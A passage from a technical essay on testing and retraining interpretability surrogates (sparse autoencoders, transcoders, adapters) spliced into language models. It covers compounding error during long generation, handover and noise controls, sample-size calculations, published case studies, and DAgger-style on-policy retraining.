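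A surrogate may also choose a different token without changing the meaning of the text. In Fu, Ge and colleagues' *R2R* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model predicts each token of text written by a 32-billion-parameter one. Their tokens differed at 10.8% of 7.6 million positions. At each of these positions, Fu and colleagues had the large model finish the sentence twice, once after its own token and once after the small model's, and asked another language model whether the meaning had changed. The meaning had changed in fewer than half of these cases, or 4.9% of all positions. The rest were differences such as "let us" for "let's".

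The two models' tokens differed 6.8% of the time in mathematics, 10.3% in code and 20.2% in general questions. Differences that changed the meaning occurred 2.8%, 4.7% and 9.7% of the time, so their share of all differences varied less by subject, from 41% to 48%. Judging each difference only to the end of the sentence is a shortcut, since some errors show only later and others get corrected, but it seems to have worked reasonably well. When the small model's token was kept wherever the judge saw no change of meaning, the combination still solved 16 of 17 competition problems that the large model had solved.

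### Handing the text back to the original

The handover test measures lasting damage directly. The surrogate writes the first part of an answer, the original model writes the rest, and the researcher scores the result. These answers are a practical version of the mixed texts in the proof of the bound that includes recoverability, $u$.

In another invented example, suppose the original solves 60% of a set of problems and the surrogate solves 45%. If the original takes over after 500 tokens of the surrogate's text, it solves 58%, and if it takes over after 2,000 tokens, it solves 47%. The surrogate's first 500 tokens therefore lower the solve rate by 2 points, the next 1,500 by 11, and the rest by 2. Most of the loss comes from the text between tokens 500 and 2,000, and the original can't make it up after taking over.

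The original model has to process the surrogate's text from the tokens. If it reuses the stored keys and values, it also uses the surrogate's altered activations, and the test can't separate damage from the text from error inside the forward pass. Answers that the surrogate finished before the handover keep their scores. It is best to use all of the surrogate's texts. Using only its failures overstates how well the original recovers from them, because the surrogate failed some of those problems by chance.

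Studies of how reasoning models recover from their own mistakes start from failed solutions and account for this with a baseline. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cuts failed solutions by Qwen3-4B at ten evenly spaced points, samples 16 continuations from each, and compares their success rate with that of fresh attempts at the same problem. In its examples, success was high after early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) uses nine cuts, from 10% to 90% of the solution, with 32 continuations each. In both papers, the same model wrote the prefix and the continuation. To test a surrogate, the surrogate would write the prefix and the original model would write the continuation. A sharp drop in success would then mark the passage to examine first.

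Recovery also depends on how robust the original is. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) inserts misleading text into solutions to problems that all the tested models normally solve every time. One 1.5-billion-parameter model got 44% right when the misleading text came at the beginning and 62 to 67% when it came later. A researcher could insert mistakes into the original's own text in the same way. If the original recovers from these mistakes but not from the surrogate's text, the surrogate's errors are probably unusually harmful. If it recovers from neither, the original is fragile, and an excellent surrogate might look bad over long texts.

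In a handover test on loops, Yu and colleagues cut the students' texts 200 tokens after the repetition began and had the teacher, Qwen3-8B, continue greedily for 256 tokens. The teacher carried on the loop in 93% of cases, meaning that at least 80% of the eight-token sequences in its continuation already appeared at the end of the student's text. Qwen3-8B is a capable model, so we shouldn't expect an original model to break a surrogate's loop once it is well established.

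A related tool mixes two models token by token. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied what reinforcement learning had added to a 4-billion-parameter base model. Their decoder generates text with the base model but uses the trained model's top token wherever the two models rank different tokens first. This happened at about 4% of positions. Accuracy on 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, closing 90.5% of the gap to the trained model's 19.3%.

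If a surrogate replaced the base model and the original model replaced the trained one, the decoder would measure how much of the accuracy gap comes from positions where their top choices differ. The 4% figure should be read with caution because each inserted token also affects the text after it. The mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's, and forcing the opening word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. Zhang and colleagues also ran a control that kept this opening but inserted the base model's own top choice wherever the two models later disagreed. Accuracy reached only 14.7%, so most of the benefit came from the trained model's choices rather than from less sampling.

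### Controls

The simplest control is to rerun the original model with a new seed and compare the two runs. Accuracy, length and repetition rate will differ a little between them, and a gap of that size between surrogate and original is not evidence that the models differ. This variation can be larger than expected. Across Zhang and colleagues' runs, the base model's accuracy on the same 120 problems ranged from 8.2 to 10.3%, and the trained model's accuracy on 30 problems ranged from 20.4 to 23.3%.

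This control doesn't work for KL, which is zero when a model is compared with itself. For the ratio, one can split the original's samples into two halves, compute the surrogate's KL on each half, and divide one by the other. The result should be close to 1 at every position, and its spread shows how far the real ratio has to be from 1 before the difference is meaningful.

Greedy texts can also diverge for reasons unrelated to the surrogate. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) shows that the same model's answers start to differ when only the software running it changes, and that they differ earlier on difficult benchmarks. Rounding also contributes. In the 16-bit format that Felicio used, the top two tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.2% of greedy steps, and at 6.2% in the worst case. That is comparable to the total disagreement rate of a good compressed copy. Both models should therefore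 run in the same software, with the final logits in 32-bit precision.

A random-noise control tests whether the surrogate's errors have different effects from random errors of the same size. At each position, the researcher measures the length of the reconstruction error and adds a random vector of that length to the true activation. The error can be measured during generation because an SAE's input and output are both available, and the MLP that a transcoder replaced can be run alongside it. The noisy model then generates its own texts and is tested in the same way.

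If the original model, with random noise added to match the size of the surrogate's error, drifts as much as the surrogate, the size of the error is enough to explain the drift. If the surrogate drifts more, the likely reason is that its errors point in harmful directions or recur in the same contexts. But noise in uniformly random directions disturbs the model too little for a fair comparison, as the experiments on GPT-2 small showed, so the random vectors should at least have the covariance of real activations. A stricter comparison adjusts the noise until its per-token KL on the original's contexts equals the surrogate's. Both models then have the same teacher-forced score, so any difference in the ratio must come from how they behave on their own text.

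### Sample sizes

Accuracy needs more samples than people tend to expect. To detect a difference $d$ between two accuracies $a$ and $b$ with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent samples per model is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[a(1-a)+b(1-b)\big]}{d^2}$$

When the rates are near 50%, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 1,570 samples per model. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 390, and a 2-point difference about 9,800.

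Pairing reduces the number of prompts needed. If both models answer the same prompts, that number depends on how often exactly one of them is right. For unrelated models with accuracy near 50%, this happens on half of the prompts, but if it happens on only 20%, 620 prompts are enough to detect a 5-point difference. Using the same random numbers to sample from both models can help further, because the models then tend to be right or wrong on the same prompts. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40% fewer samples to compare two Llama models of different sizes on multiple-choice questions, and up to 75% fewer for models that were very similar. A good surrogate should be similar to its original, so the saving could be large, though it probably shrinks when the texts are thousands of tokens long and diverge early.

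Sampling more answers to the same prompts adds less information than sampling answers to new prompts. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, 1,600 answers, 16 to each of 100 prompts, carry about as much information on overall accuracy as 290 independent answers. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole prompts, as Zhang and colleagues do. With 16 answers to each of their 120 problems, their figure of 90.5% has an interval from 77.0% to 108.6%.

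The same resampling works for KL. Each text supplies thousands of positions, so estimating the KL ratio usually takes far fewer texts than estimating accuracy. However, positions within a text are correlated, and a handful of texts can dominate the average. Finding rare failures takes the most texts. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one text in 1,000, a researcher needs about 3,000 texts.

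When a test finds no significant difference, the confidence interval matters most because it gives the range of differences consistent with the data. If the original model scores 60% and the surrogate 59%, with an interval from 6 points below the original to 4 above, the surrogate may be faithful or may have lost a tenth of the original's accuracy.

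## What happened when spliced surrogates generated text

Few researchers seem to have let a spliced surrogate write long texts and scored the results. Even earlier experiments that suppressed groups of features mostly stopped at next-token predictions or short completions, according to Hu and colleagues. The main exception is Hu and colleagues' own surrogates, which wrote answers averaging about 13,000 tokens on the hardest benchmark. The other cases involve small models, images or short answers, and one is not a generation test, though it sounds like one.

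### Transcoder adapters

Hu and colleagues' surrogates combine a reasoning model's attention layers with its base model's MLPs, and transcoder adapters supply what reasoning training changed in each MLP. At layer $\ell$ the surrogate computes

$$\hat h_\ell = \hat h'_\ell + \text{MLP}^{\text{base}}_\ell(\hat h'_\ell) + \text{TC}_\ell(\hat h'_\ell)$$

where TC is the adapter. Since the base MLP already does most of the work, the adapters need only 0.1 to 10 active features per layer and token on average, compared with the 20 to 200 that are typical when a sparse replacement has to reconstruct everything.

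Hu and colleagues studied two pairs of models. The original in the smaller pair is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 800,000 samples from a larger reasoning model. The original in the larger pair is QwQ-32B. The adapters for both pairs were trained on the same 50,000 reasoning transcripts, about 380 million tokens of mathematics, code and science, all written by QwQ-32B. The larger surrogate was therefore trained on text that its original had written, and the smaller one on text by a different reasoning model.

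The training loss has these parts, apart from a sparsity penalty:

- the KL from the original's output distribution to the surrogate's, with all adapters active
- the squared difference between the two models' activations at every layer, relative to the size of the original's
- two "bridging" terms, one for running the surrogate up to a random layer and the original from there on, and one for the reverse, each penalising the KL from the original's output to the mixed model's

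The first term trains the adapters with errors propagating from layer to layer, as they do in generation. The bridging terms discourage later adapters from compensating for the mistakes of earlier ones, a problem that Bushnaq and colleagues had found in transcoders. When Hu and colleagues left out the bridging terms, the activations still matched closely, but the KL rose when they mixed layers of the two models. Together, the output and bridging losses roughly tripled the compute needed for training.

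For the teacher-forced test, Hu and colleagues ran the smaller surrogate on five million tokens sampled from its original model. For free generation, they sampled answers to four benchmarks at a temperature of 0.7, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The hardest mathematics benchmark was AIME25, which has 30 competition problems. The models answered each problem ten times. For comparison, the table includes the hybrid, which is the surrogate without its adapters, and a version of the hybrid in which they fine-tuned all the MLP weights to match the original's output.

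| Model | Top-1 disagreement on the original's text | Repetitive answers on AIME25 | Repetitive answers, average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned MLPs | 8.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Adapters, about 10 active features | 9.2% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Adapters, about 0.1 active features | 13.6% | 26.7% | 12.0% |
| Hybrid | 28.5% | 44.3% | 31.6% |

An agreement rate can mean little by itself. The hybrid agreed with the original at 71.5% of positions, higher than the 50 to 67% that other researchers reported for their surrogates on other text. But it solved only 5% of the AIME25 problems and wrote about 1,700 tokens per answer. Even the base model agreed with the original 61% of the time, because many tokens in a reasoning transcript are easy to predict.

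With the adapters, the surrogate's answers were about as long as the original's on each benchmark, from around 4,000 tokens on the easier MATH500 problems to 13,000 on AIME25. In the larger pair, the surrogate was nearly as accurate as the original. In the smaller pair, the adapters typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added.

### Surviving a thousand disagreements

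At a disagreement rate of 9.2%, the two models' texts would stay identical for about 11 tokens on average under greedy decoding. After about 22 tokens, the worst-case bound on total error no longer rules out any amount of error. If that rate held throughout a 13,000-token answer, the models would rank different tokens first at about 1,200 positions. The surrogate still solved many of the problems, so most of these disagreements must have been harmless or recoverable.

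A rough calculation shows how harmless these disagreements are. If a surrogate keeps 80% of the original's correct answers, and each of the 1,200 disagreements has the same small chance of ruining the answer for good, that chance is about 1 in 5,400. The real figure could differ a good deal, since the disagreement rate was measured on the original's text and may be higher on the surrogate's own. Similar accuracy also doesn't mean the two models solved the same problems.

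The surrogates clearly fell into loops more often than the original model. The sparsest adapters disagreed with the original only about one and a half times as often as the densest, but produced more than four times as many repetitive answers on AIME25. The densest adapters looped roughly 0.7 times per 100,000 tokens on MATH500 and 0.5 times on AIME25, while the sparsest looped 0.9 times on MATH500 and 2.1 times on AIME25. Compounding error would make loops more frequent in longer answers, which fits the increase for the sparsest adapters. However, the AIME25 problems are also harder, and many of the answers were longer than any training transcript, since Hu and colleagues had left out transcripts of 10,000 tokens or more.

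The similar answer lengths are weaker evidence than they seem. Hu and colleagues cut each answer off where one repeated phrase came to dominate a 200-token window, and counted only the tokens before the cut. This is sensible if a deployed model would have such a detector, but it leaves the loops out of the length comparison. If the sparsest adapters' loops on AIME25 started at 13,000 tokens on average and would have run to the token limit without the cutoff, counting them would have added about 5,300 tokens to the average length. Accuracy varied much less between adapters than looping did. Hu and colleagues suggest this may be because the loops occurred mainly on problems that neither model would have solved.

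They attribute the remaining accuracy gap in the smaller pair to the training text, because fine-tuning all the MLP weights left a similar gap. The result for the larger pair, whose adapters were trained on the original's own text, fits this explanation. But the fine-tuned model was also trained by teacher forcing on text it hadn't generated, so exposure bias could have lowered the accuracy of both the spliced and fine-tuned models. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the two causes.

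The adapters also had several advantages that most surrogates lack. The base model's MLPs stayed in place, so the readable features had to supply only what reasoning training had changed, though the computation in those MLPs remained unreadable. The training loss included the KL divergence at the output, whereas most transcoders learn only to reproduce activations. The training transcripts also closely resembled the text the surrogate would have to write. A surrogate that replaced whole MLPs and was trained on web pages might do much worse at the same disagreement rate.

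### Removing features and writing the answer again

A surrogate that can write coherent answers also allows a stronger test of explanations. Hu and colleagues used the adapters with about 1.4 active features to solve a problem about number bases. After about 1,100 tokens, the surrogate had correctly concluded that the two bases were 21 and 49 and that their sum was 70, and its most probable next token was "Wait".

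An attribution graph at that position traced the word mainly to features that promote hesitation words, and partly to features that respond only to formatting tokens in the prompt. Hu and colleagues found no features for checking the answer or for doubt about it. Because the surrogate had generated the text, the graph needed no error terms, but it explains only why the surrogate produced the word.

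One way to test such a graph is to remove the features and measure how far the probability of "Wait" falls on a fixed transcript. This isolates the direct effect at each position, but it can't show whether the answer would have been shorter or wrong, since the transcript is already written. It probably also underestimates the effect on the number of hesitations. The graph showed that earlier hesitation words make later ones more likely, and those earlier words stay in a fixed transcript even when the features are removed.

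Resampling avoids both problems because the edited surrogate writes a new answer. Hu and colleagues removed 5,623 features of the two kinds, 2.4% of the total. The frequency of "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens, and the average answer shrank from 7,800 tokens to 3,500, so the number of uses per answer fell from about 43 to about 2. At the original length, the lower frequency would have left about 4. Removing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

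Accuracy did not change on three of the benchmarks but fell from 26% to 20% on AIME25, results that a fixed-transcript test could not have produced. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so part of the drop may be chance.

Adding features to the hybrid had the opposite effect. The formatting features alone raised the frequency of "wait" from near zero to 0.2 per 1,000 tokens, and the hesitation features alone raised it to 1.5. Together they raised it to 8.2, well above the full surrogate's 5.5, so these features are enough to produce hesitation but not to regulate it. Adding another 5,000 features, which respond just before hesitation words, lowered the frequency to the full surrogate's level.

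To test whether the explanation held for the original model, Hu and colleagues suppressed the same features in it by adding a negative copy of them. At half strength, this shortened the answers and slightly reduced accuracy. At full strength, the model became incoherent, perhaps because the features were now receiving inputs unlike those in training. If the probability of "Wait" had been the only measure, full strength might have seemed more successful.

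### A whole model in small parts

Another surrogate replaces attention as well as the MLPs. Bushnaq and colleagues split all 24 weight matrices in the layers of their 67-million-parameter model into 38,912 simpler matrices, each the product of two vectors. About 10,000 of these parts mattered. A second network estimates each part's importance for each token, and the surrogate can drop the unimportant parts, which leaves an average of 205 per token.

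When Bushnaq and colleagues dropped every part with an estimated importance of zero, the loss on held-out text rose from 2.71 to 2.94. With a threshold of 0.5, it rose to 3.02. The original model had reached these losses after 12% and 8% of its pretraining, respectively.

They also printed texts generated by the original model side by side with texts from surrogates that dropped parts in different ways. Judged by eye, most of the surrogates' texts seemed similar to the original's. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because two samples from one model also differ, and a four-layer model writes rather poor text anyway. Its 512-token context also leaves little room for slow drift.

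One comparison suggests that readability is a weak test. An optimiser chose which supposedly unimportant parts to weaken so as to do the most damage. After 20 steps, the KL was 0.83 nats per token, about 400 times the 0.002 nats that would give even a loose guarantee over 200 tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues were surprised that the text was not entirely nonsensical. After 160 steps, the KL reached 25 nats. For scale, they give about 67 nats for setting all the weight matrices to zero.

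### Feedback through an image

Image generators have a feedback loop too. FLUX.1[schnell], the model in *DifFRACT*, starts from noise and runs the same network four times, feeding the partly finished image from each step into the next, so an error in one step changes the input to the next. As with text, early steps can matter most. In one experiment, suppressing cat features during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of the images, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none.

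The later steps also depend heavily on the output of earlier ones. In attribution graphs for 20 image features, the part of the network that processes the image accounted for 10% of the influence at the first step and 95% at the last, while the text prompt's influence fell accordingly. The surrogate's images still looked much like the original model's, which is encouraging because errors in early steps could have affected later ones.

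Two features of the design make this an easier test than generating long text. The 32 transcoders replace the MLPs in only the first 16 of the network's 57 blocks, leaving the other 41 unchanged. The test also has only four steps, over which quadratic growth can make the total error at most four times what linear growth would, compared with 13,000 times in a long AIME25 answer.

Each transcoder also receives the number of the current step, which helps with covariate shift because the inputs to an MLP change as the noise turns into a picture. Without the step number, the transcoders that process the prompt had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. A language surrogate could similarly receive its position in the text, but this would not show whether it had drifted into an unusual context.

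### Written descriptions in place of an encoder

EleutherAI, a research group, tried a more radical replacement, using a language model's predictions in place of an SAE's encoder. If people or language models can describe what each feature of the SAE responds to, another language model should be able to predict from the descriptions which features are active. EleutherAI tested this on a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, with an SAE that has 131,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time.

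The predictions identified fewer than half of the active features. They correctly classified 90% of the inactive ones, but this still left about 13,000 false alarms per token, so accuracy on inactive features would need to be at least 99.9%. EleutherAI says that finding fewer than half of the active features can be enough for "coherent" text, because the strongest features are the easiest to identify. But it bases this on loss and KL for fixed passages, not on text that the altered model wrote. When the predictions missed some of the strongest features, the KL could exceed 10 nats.

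Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, ran a similar test on one MLP of Pythia-160m. A transcoder alone raised the loss to that of a version of the model trained on 25% of the data. With predicted activations, the loss matched that of a version trained on only 10 to 15%, about as bad as setting the MLP's output to zero. The predicted activations had already been corrected so that each feature's distribution matched that of its true activations. They expected that rewriting all the MLPs this way would make the model completely unusable.

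These tests were also teacher-forced, and each prediction covered only the last token of a passage. The amount of computation required helps explain why. The transcoder has 32,768 features, and each needs its own query to an 8-billion-parameter language model for every token. Generating 200 tokens would therefore take about 6.6 million queries for a single MLP.

### Incoherence with an autoencoder at every token

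One clear failure involved LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a model that answers questions about images. It turns an image into tokens and processes them together with the question's text. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on five of the model's layers. Each SAE had about 32,000 features, of which only 5 were active per token on average. The training data were mostly images with captions and simple instructions.

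On held-out captions, the share of loss recovered was fairly competitive with SAEs for text-only models. Rajaram and colleagues then tested the spliced model on three question-answering benchmarks. Accuracy dropped slightly when they spliced only at the image tokens, but fell to near chance when they spliced at all tokens, where the model failed to give a coherent response.

The good result for image tokens offers limited reassurance because the model reads these tokens but never generates them, and it makes little use of them in its later layers. When Rajaram and colleagues set all the image tokens' activations to zero after layer 12, the model still wrote coherent descriptions. Even a poor SAE could therefore pass this test in a later layer.

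They think the failure at all tokens probably comes from the difference between the training captions and the more complex multiple-choice questions. This would be covariate shift, but not necessarily compounding error. The splice acts on the question too, so the surrogate may have been badly wrong before it generated its first token, and a multiple-choice answer needs few tokens. Measuring the KL at the first token of the answer would help separate the two. If it is already high there, a teacher-forced test on the benchmark questions would have caught the problem. A KL that starts low and rises over the model's own answer would point to feedback.

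## Retraining the surrogate on contexts it produces

When a surrogate's KL is much higher on its own text than on the original model's, more training on a corpus may not help, because the corpus contains few of the contexts in which the surrogate fails. A more direct remedy is to train the surrogate on text it has generated, with the original model supplying the targets. Nobody seems to have published this for SAEs or transcoders, so the evidence comes from robotics, small models that imitate larger ones, and compressed models.

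### DAgger

Ross and colleagues call their algorithm DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a first learner on the expert's states and actions.
2. Let the current learner perform the task, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these states and the expert's answers to the data from all earlier rounds.
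5. Train a new learner on the whole collection and go back to step 2.
6. After $N$ rounds, keep the learner that does best in validation runs.

In step 2 the expert can take some of the actions, so that a poor early learner doesn't fill the data with useless states. The expert's share of the actions has to shrink towards zero over the rounds. In practice, having the expert act only in the first round often worked best.

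The guarantee comes from online learning, the study of algorithms that make a series of choices and find out the loss of each one only afterwards. In round $i$ the choice is a learner $\pi_i$, and the loss $\ell_i(\pi)$ is the error that a learner $\pi$ makes on the states $\pi_i$ visits. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \underbrace{\min_\pi \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi)}_{\varepsilon_N} + \gamma_N, \qquad \gamma_N \to 0$$

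Each term on the left is a learner's error on its own states, which we want to be small. On the right, $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single learner on the pooled data. At least one learner in the series must do as well as the average, so its error on its own states is at most $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$. Its excess cost then grows at most linearly with length, by the bound that includes recoverability.

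Retraining on all the data so far is a no-regret strategy if the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum. The training losses of SAEs and transcoders aren't strongly convex, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. A sparse replacement also has to fit both ordinary text and its own odd text with a limited number of active features, so $\varepsilon_N$ may stay well above zero. Finally, the theory requires roughly $uT$ rounds, which is 500 for texts of 500 tokens even if $u$ is 1.

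Ross and colleagues needed far fewer rounds in their experiments. In the racing game, each round added one lap of about 1,000 examples, and after 15 rounds the learner never fell off the track. The human driver's extra laps hadn't helped because they were too similar to show how to recover from a mistake.

In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. A learner trained only on the planner's runs often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching them. A learner trained with DAgger learned to escape, because its data came to include those positions and the planner's moves for getting out of them. It travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

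A third test, on handwriting, is closer to text generation because the learner used its guess at each letter to help it read the next. DAgger raised the share of correct letters from 83.6% to 85.5%. The gain may be modest because the previous guess is only a small part of the input. When a surrogate for a language model generates text, its own tokens soon make up most of the context.

### A version for spliced surrogates

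For a spliced surrogate, the algorithm becomes:

1. Train the replacements on fixed text until the surrogate writes coherently.
2. Choose prompts like those in the planned experiment, and let the surrogate continue them with every replacement active and no error terms.
3. Run the original once over each finished text. At every position, record its next-token distribution, its activations, or both.
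4. Add the texts and labels to the training data, and keep some of the earlier text so that fidelity on ordinary contexts doesn't suffer.
5. Update only the replacements' parameters, to reduce the disagreement with the labels plus the sparsity penalty. Treat the generated tokens as fixed, with no gradient through the sampling.
6. Generate fresh texts, measure KL, repetition and length, and return to step 2 while they improve.

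The choice of label in step 3 affects what a transcoder learns:

| Label | What training rewards |
|---|---|
| The original's next-token distribution | Any change that brings the output closer to the original's |
| The MLP's output on the original's activations | Copying the MLP on new text, but only for exact inputs |
| The MLP's output on the surrogate's altered activations | Copying the MLP on the inputs the transcoder will receive |
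| The original's activation after the layer | Copying the MLP and also undoing errors from earlier layers |

Running each MLP on the surrogate's altered activations probably suits interpretability best, because it covers the right inputs without training a transcoder to correct other layers' errors. But it treats errors of the same size alike, whereas training on the next-token distribution gives most weight to errors that change the output. Combining the two seems sensible.

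The labels can also be correct but unhelpful. For the surrogate that writes "soup" forever after one stray "soup", the labels help if the original model would return to a normal sentence, because they train the surrogate to leave the loop. If the original would continue the loop, the labels inside it train the surrogate to keep repeating, and only the label just before the first stray "soup" helps. A simple precaution is to cut each text shortly after a loop begins.

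Ross and Bagnell's algorithm AggreVaTe is a more thorough remedy. It trains the learner to choose actions that lead to a low total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Training a surrogate this way would require the original to finish a text for each training example, which takes a lot of computation. The method can also fail when the expert is much better than any possible learner. In their example, the expert takes a short road along a cliff, and the learner follows and falls off, although it could have managed a longer, safer road.

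### The cost of 10,000 texts

Ten thousand texts of 500 tokens come to 5 million tokens. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and about six to train on it. Generating, labelling and training with an 8-billion-parameter model would therefore take about

$$(2+2+6)\times 8\cdot10^{9}\times 5\cdot10^{6} = 4\cdot10^{17}$$

operations, or 17 minutes on a processor that sustains $4\cdot10^{14}$ per second. Wide transcoders add to this. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B with 131,072 features each. At that width, the encoders for all 32 layers would hold about 17 billion weights, twice as many as the model itself, and the total would roughly double.

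Retraining takes longer in practice because processors work inefficiently when they generate one token at a time. Chen, Liu and colleagues used 57 GPU-hours to train a compressed 4-billion-parameter model on roughly 13,000 of its own answers (*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, 2026). Most research groups can still afford this.

Storage is a bigger problem than computation. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the full next-token distributions for 5 million positions take up about 1.3 terabytes, and so do the activations of 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each. One can avoid storing this much data by computing labels during training, or by keeping only the most probable tokens and grouping the rest.

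### Less effort than full retraining

The easiest change is to train the surrogate on samples from the original model instead of a corpus. Researchers can generate these samples once and reuse them for every surrogate of that model. Training then covers the contexts used in the bounds on compounding error, but it still includes none of the surrogate's own mistakes. Hu and colleagues did this for their larger pair of models. The transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, were trained on 10 billion tokens from a web corpus, even though they were meant for analysing reasoning.

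A mixture of sources takes more work. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, describe a training loss for a student model with an adjustable share $\lambda$ of its own text:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fixed text}}\big[D(p\,\|\,q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{student's text}}\big[D(p\,\|\,q)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the teacher, $q$ is the student, and $D$ is a divergence such as KL, averaged over the tokens of a text. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives ordinary teacher-forced distillation, and setting it to 1 gives fully on-policy training, which requires generating new text as the student changes.

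Two models can also each write part of a training text. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, had a student model begin an answer, cut it off at a random point and had the teacher finish it. After the student trained on 7,700 such answers, its accuracy rose from 74.2% to 74.8% on one mathematics benchmark and stayed at 83.3% on another, so the benefit is uncertain. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, had the teacher begin and the student continue. For a surrogate, starting with the teacher's text would keep the early text sensible while still showing the surrogate some of its own tokens.

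### Scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling resembles DAgger but has a flaw that DAgger avoids. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015), the model reads either the true token or one it has produced itself, chosen at random at each position in a training sentence. The probability of reading the true token starts at 100% and falls during training. The target remains the next word of the training sentence, even when the model has read its own tokens.

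On image captions, this raised the BLEU score from 28.8 to 30.6. Always using the model's own tokens during training lowered it to 11.2. Replacing true tokens with random words gave 29.2, so part of the gain may have come from noise in the context rather than from training on the model's own mistakes.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proves that the training objective is inconsistent, meaning that even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, its optimum is the wrong distribution. Suppose the training data contain only "cold beer" and "hot tea", equally often. If the true sentence is "cold beer" but the model's sample replaces "cold" with "hot", the model is trained to predict "beer" after "hot".

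Let $k$ be the probability of keeping the true first word. Once the model has learned the right frequencies for the first word, the best prediction for the second is

$$q(w\mid c) = k\,p(w\mid c) + (1-k)\,p(w)$$

where $p(w)$ is how often $w$ occurs in that position overall. With $k=0.5$, the trained model writes "tea" after "hot" only 75% of the time and "beer" the other 25%. As $k$ approaches zero, the model learns to ignore the context altogether. Huszár suspects that scheduled sampling did well on captions partly because training stopped before it reached this optimum.

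The problem arises because we can't ask the author of a corpus how a different sentence would have continued. When we train a surrogate, though, we can run the original model on the context ending in "hot" and use its prediction as the label. A surrogate that matched the original in every context would therefore minimise the loss, whichever mixture of contexts we trained it on. If a sparse surrogate can't match the original everywhere, the mixture still affects which contexts it fits best.

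### Results from distilled and compressed models

On-policy distillation has worked well for small language models. Agarwal and colleagues started with T5 students of 77 to 800 million parameters that could already do the tasks passably. Training on the students' own text improved them 2.1 times as much as the usual methods did in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. Later work has found similar benefits in newer models.

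The closest case to a spliced surrogate is a quantized model, a copy of a network with its weights rounded to a few bits. The copy has the same architecture as the original and imitates it imperfectly. Chen, Liu and colleagues compressed four small models to 2.79 or 1.88 bits per weight. Rounding alone left the models useless for generating answers, so the researchers first trained each one on a fixed corpus to match the original's next-token distributions.

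This worked much better for short answers than for long ones. On average, six compressed Qwen3 models kept 86% of the original's score on multiple-choice questions that required no generation. They kept 56% on arithmetic problems with answers of about 130 tokens, 27% on the MATH-500 benchmark (about 410 tokens), and 16% on competition problems (about 3,200 tokens). The longer tasks are also harder, so length doesn't explain the whole decline. But many answers ended in loops, which looked like compounding error.

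On-policy training removed most of the loops. These are the results on MATH-500 for the smallest model, at 2.79 bits:

| | Original | Trained on fixed text | After further on-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers ending in repetition | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Answers reaching the length limit | 27% | 95% | 53% |
| Accuracy | 27.2% | 10.4% | 24.2% |

Chen and colleagues compared on-policy training with teacher forcing, using the same starting models, prompts and number of training steps for both. The teacher-forced models trained on answers written by the teacher, which corresponds to training a surrogate on the original's samples. On-policy training did better in all 16 comparisons. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, MATH-500 accuracy rose from 20.6% to 23.2% with teacher forcing and to 45.6% with on-policy training. Even with three times as many training steps, the teacher-forced models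 scored 9 to 18 points lower on arithmetic.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy text, because the on-policy models also received rewards for correct answers and the teacher-forced ones didn't. The imitation term made up almost all of the loss in the run that Chen and colleagues plot, which suggests that the rewards played a minor part. A surrogate shouldn't receive such rewards anyway, since it should reproduce the original's mistakes as well as its successes. The smallest compressed model ended up scoring 43.1% on arithmetic, above its original's 41.6%, an improvement that is useful in a product but makes the model a worse imitation.

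Two other findings are encouraging for surrogates. For students of 1.7 billion parameters or more, a larger teacher was no better overall than the student's own uncompressed version. That version corresponds to the only teacher a surrogate can have. One model that initially produced almost random tokens began to write usable text within about 30 steps. However, on-policy training could adjust all of the compressed models' weights, so a spliced surrogate may recover less.

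The choice of divergence also matters more for surrogates. Chen and colleagues use the reverse KL, from student to teacher, but Agarwal and colleagues found that it makes generated text less diverse. A surrogate trained this way could lose rare behaviours that a researcher wants to study, so the forward KL, from original to surrogate, or a mixture of the two, is probably safer.

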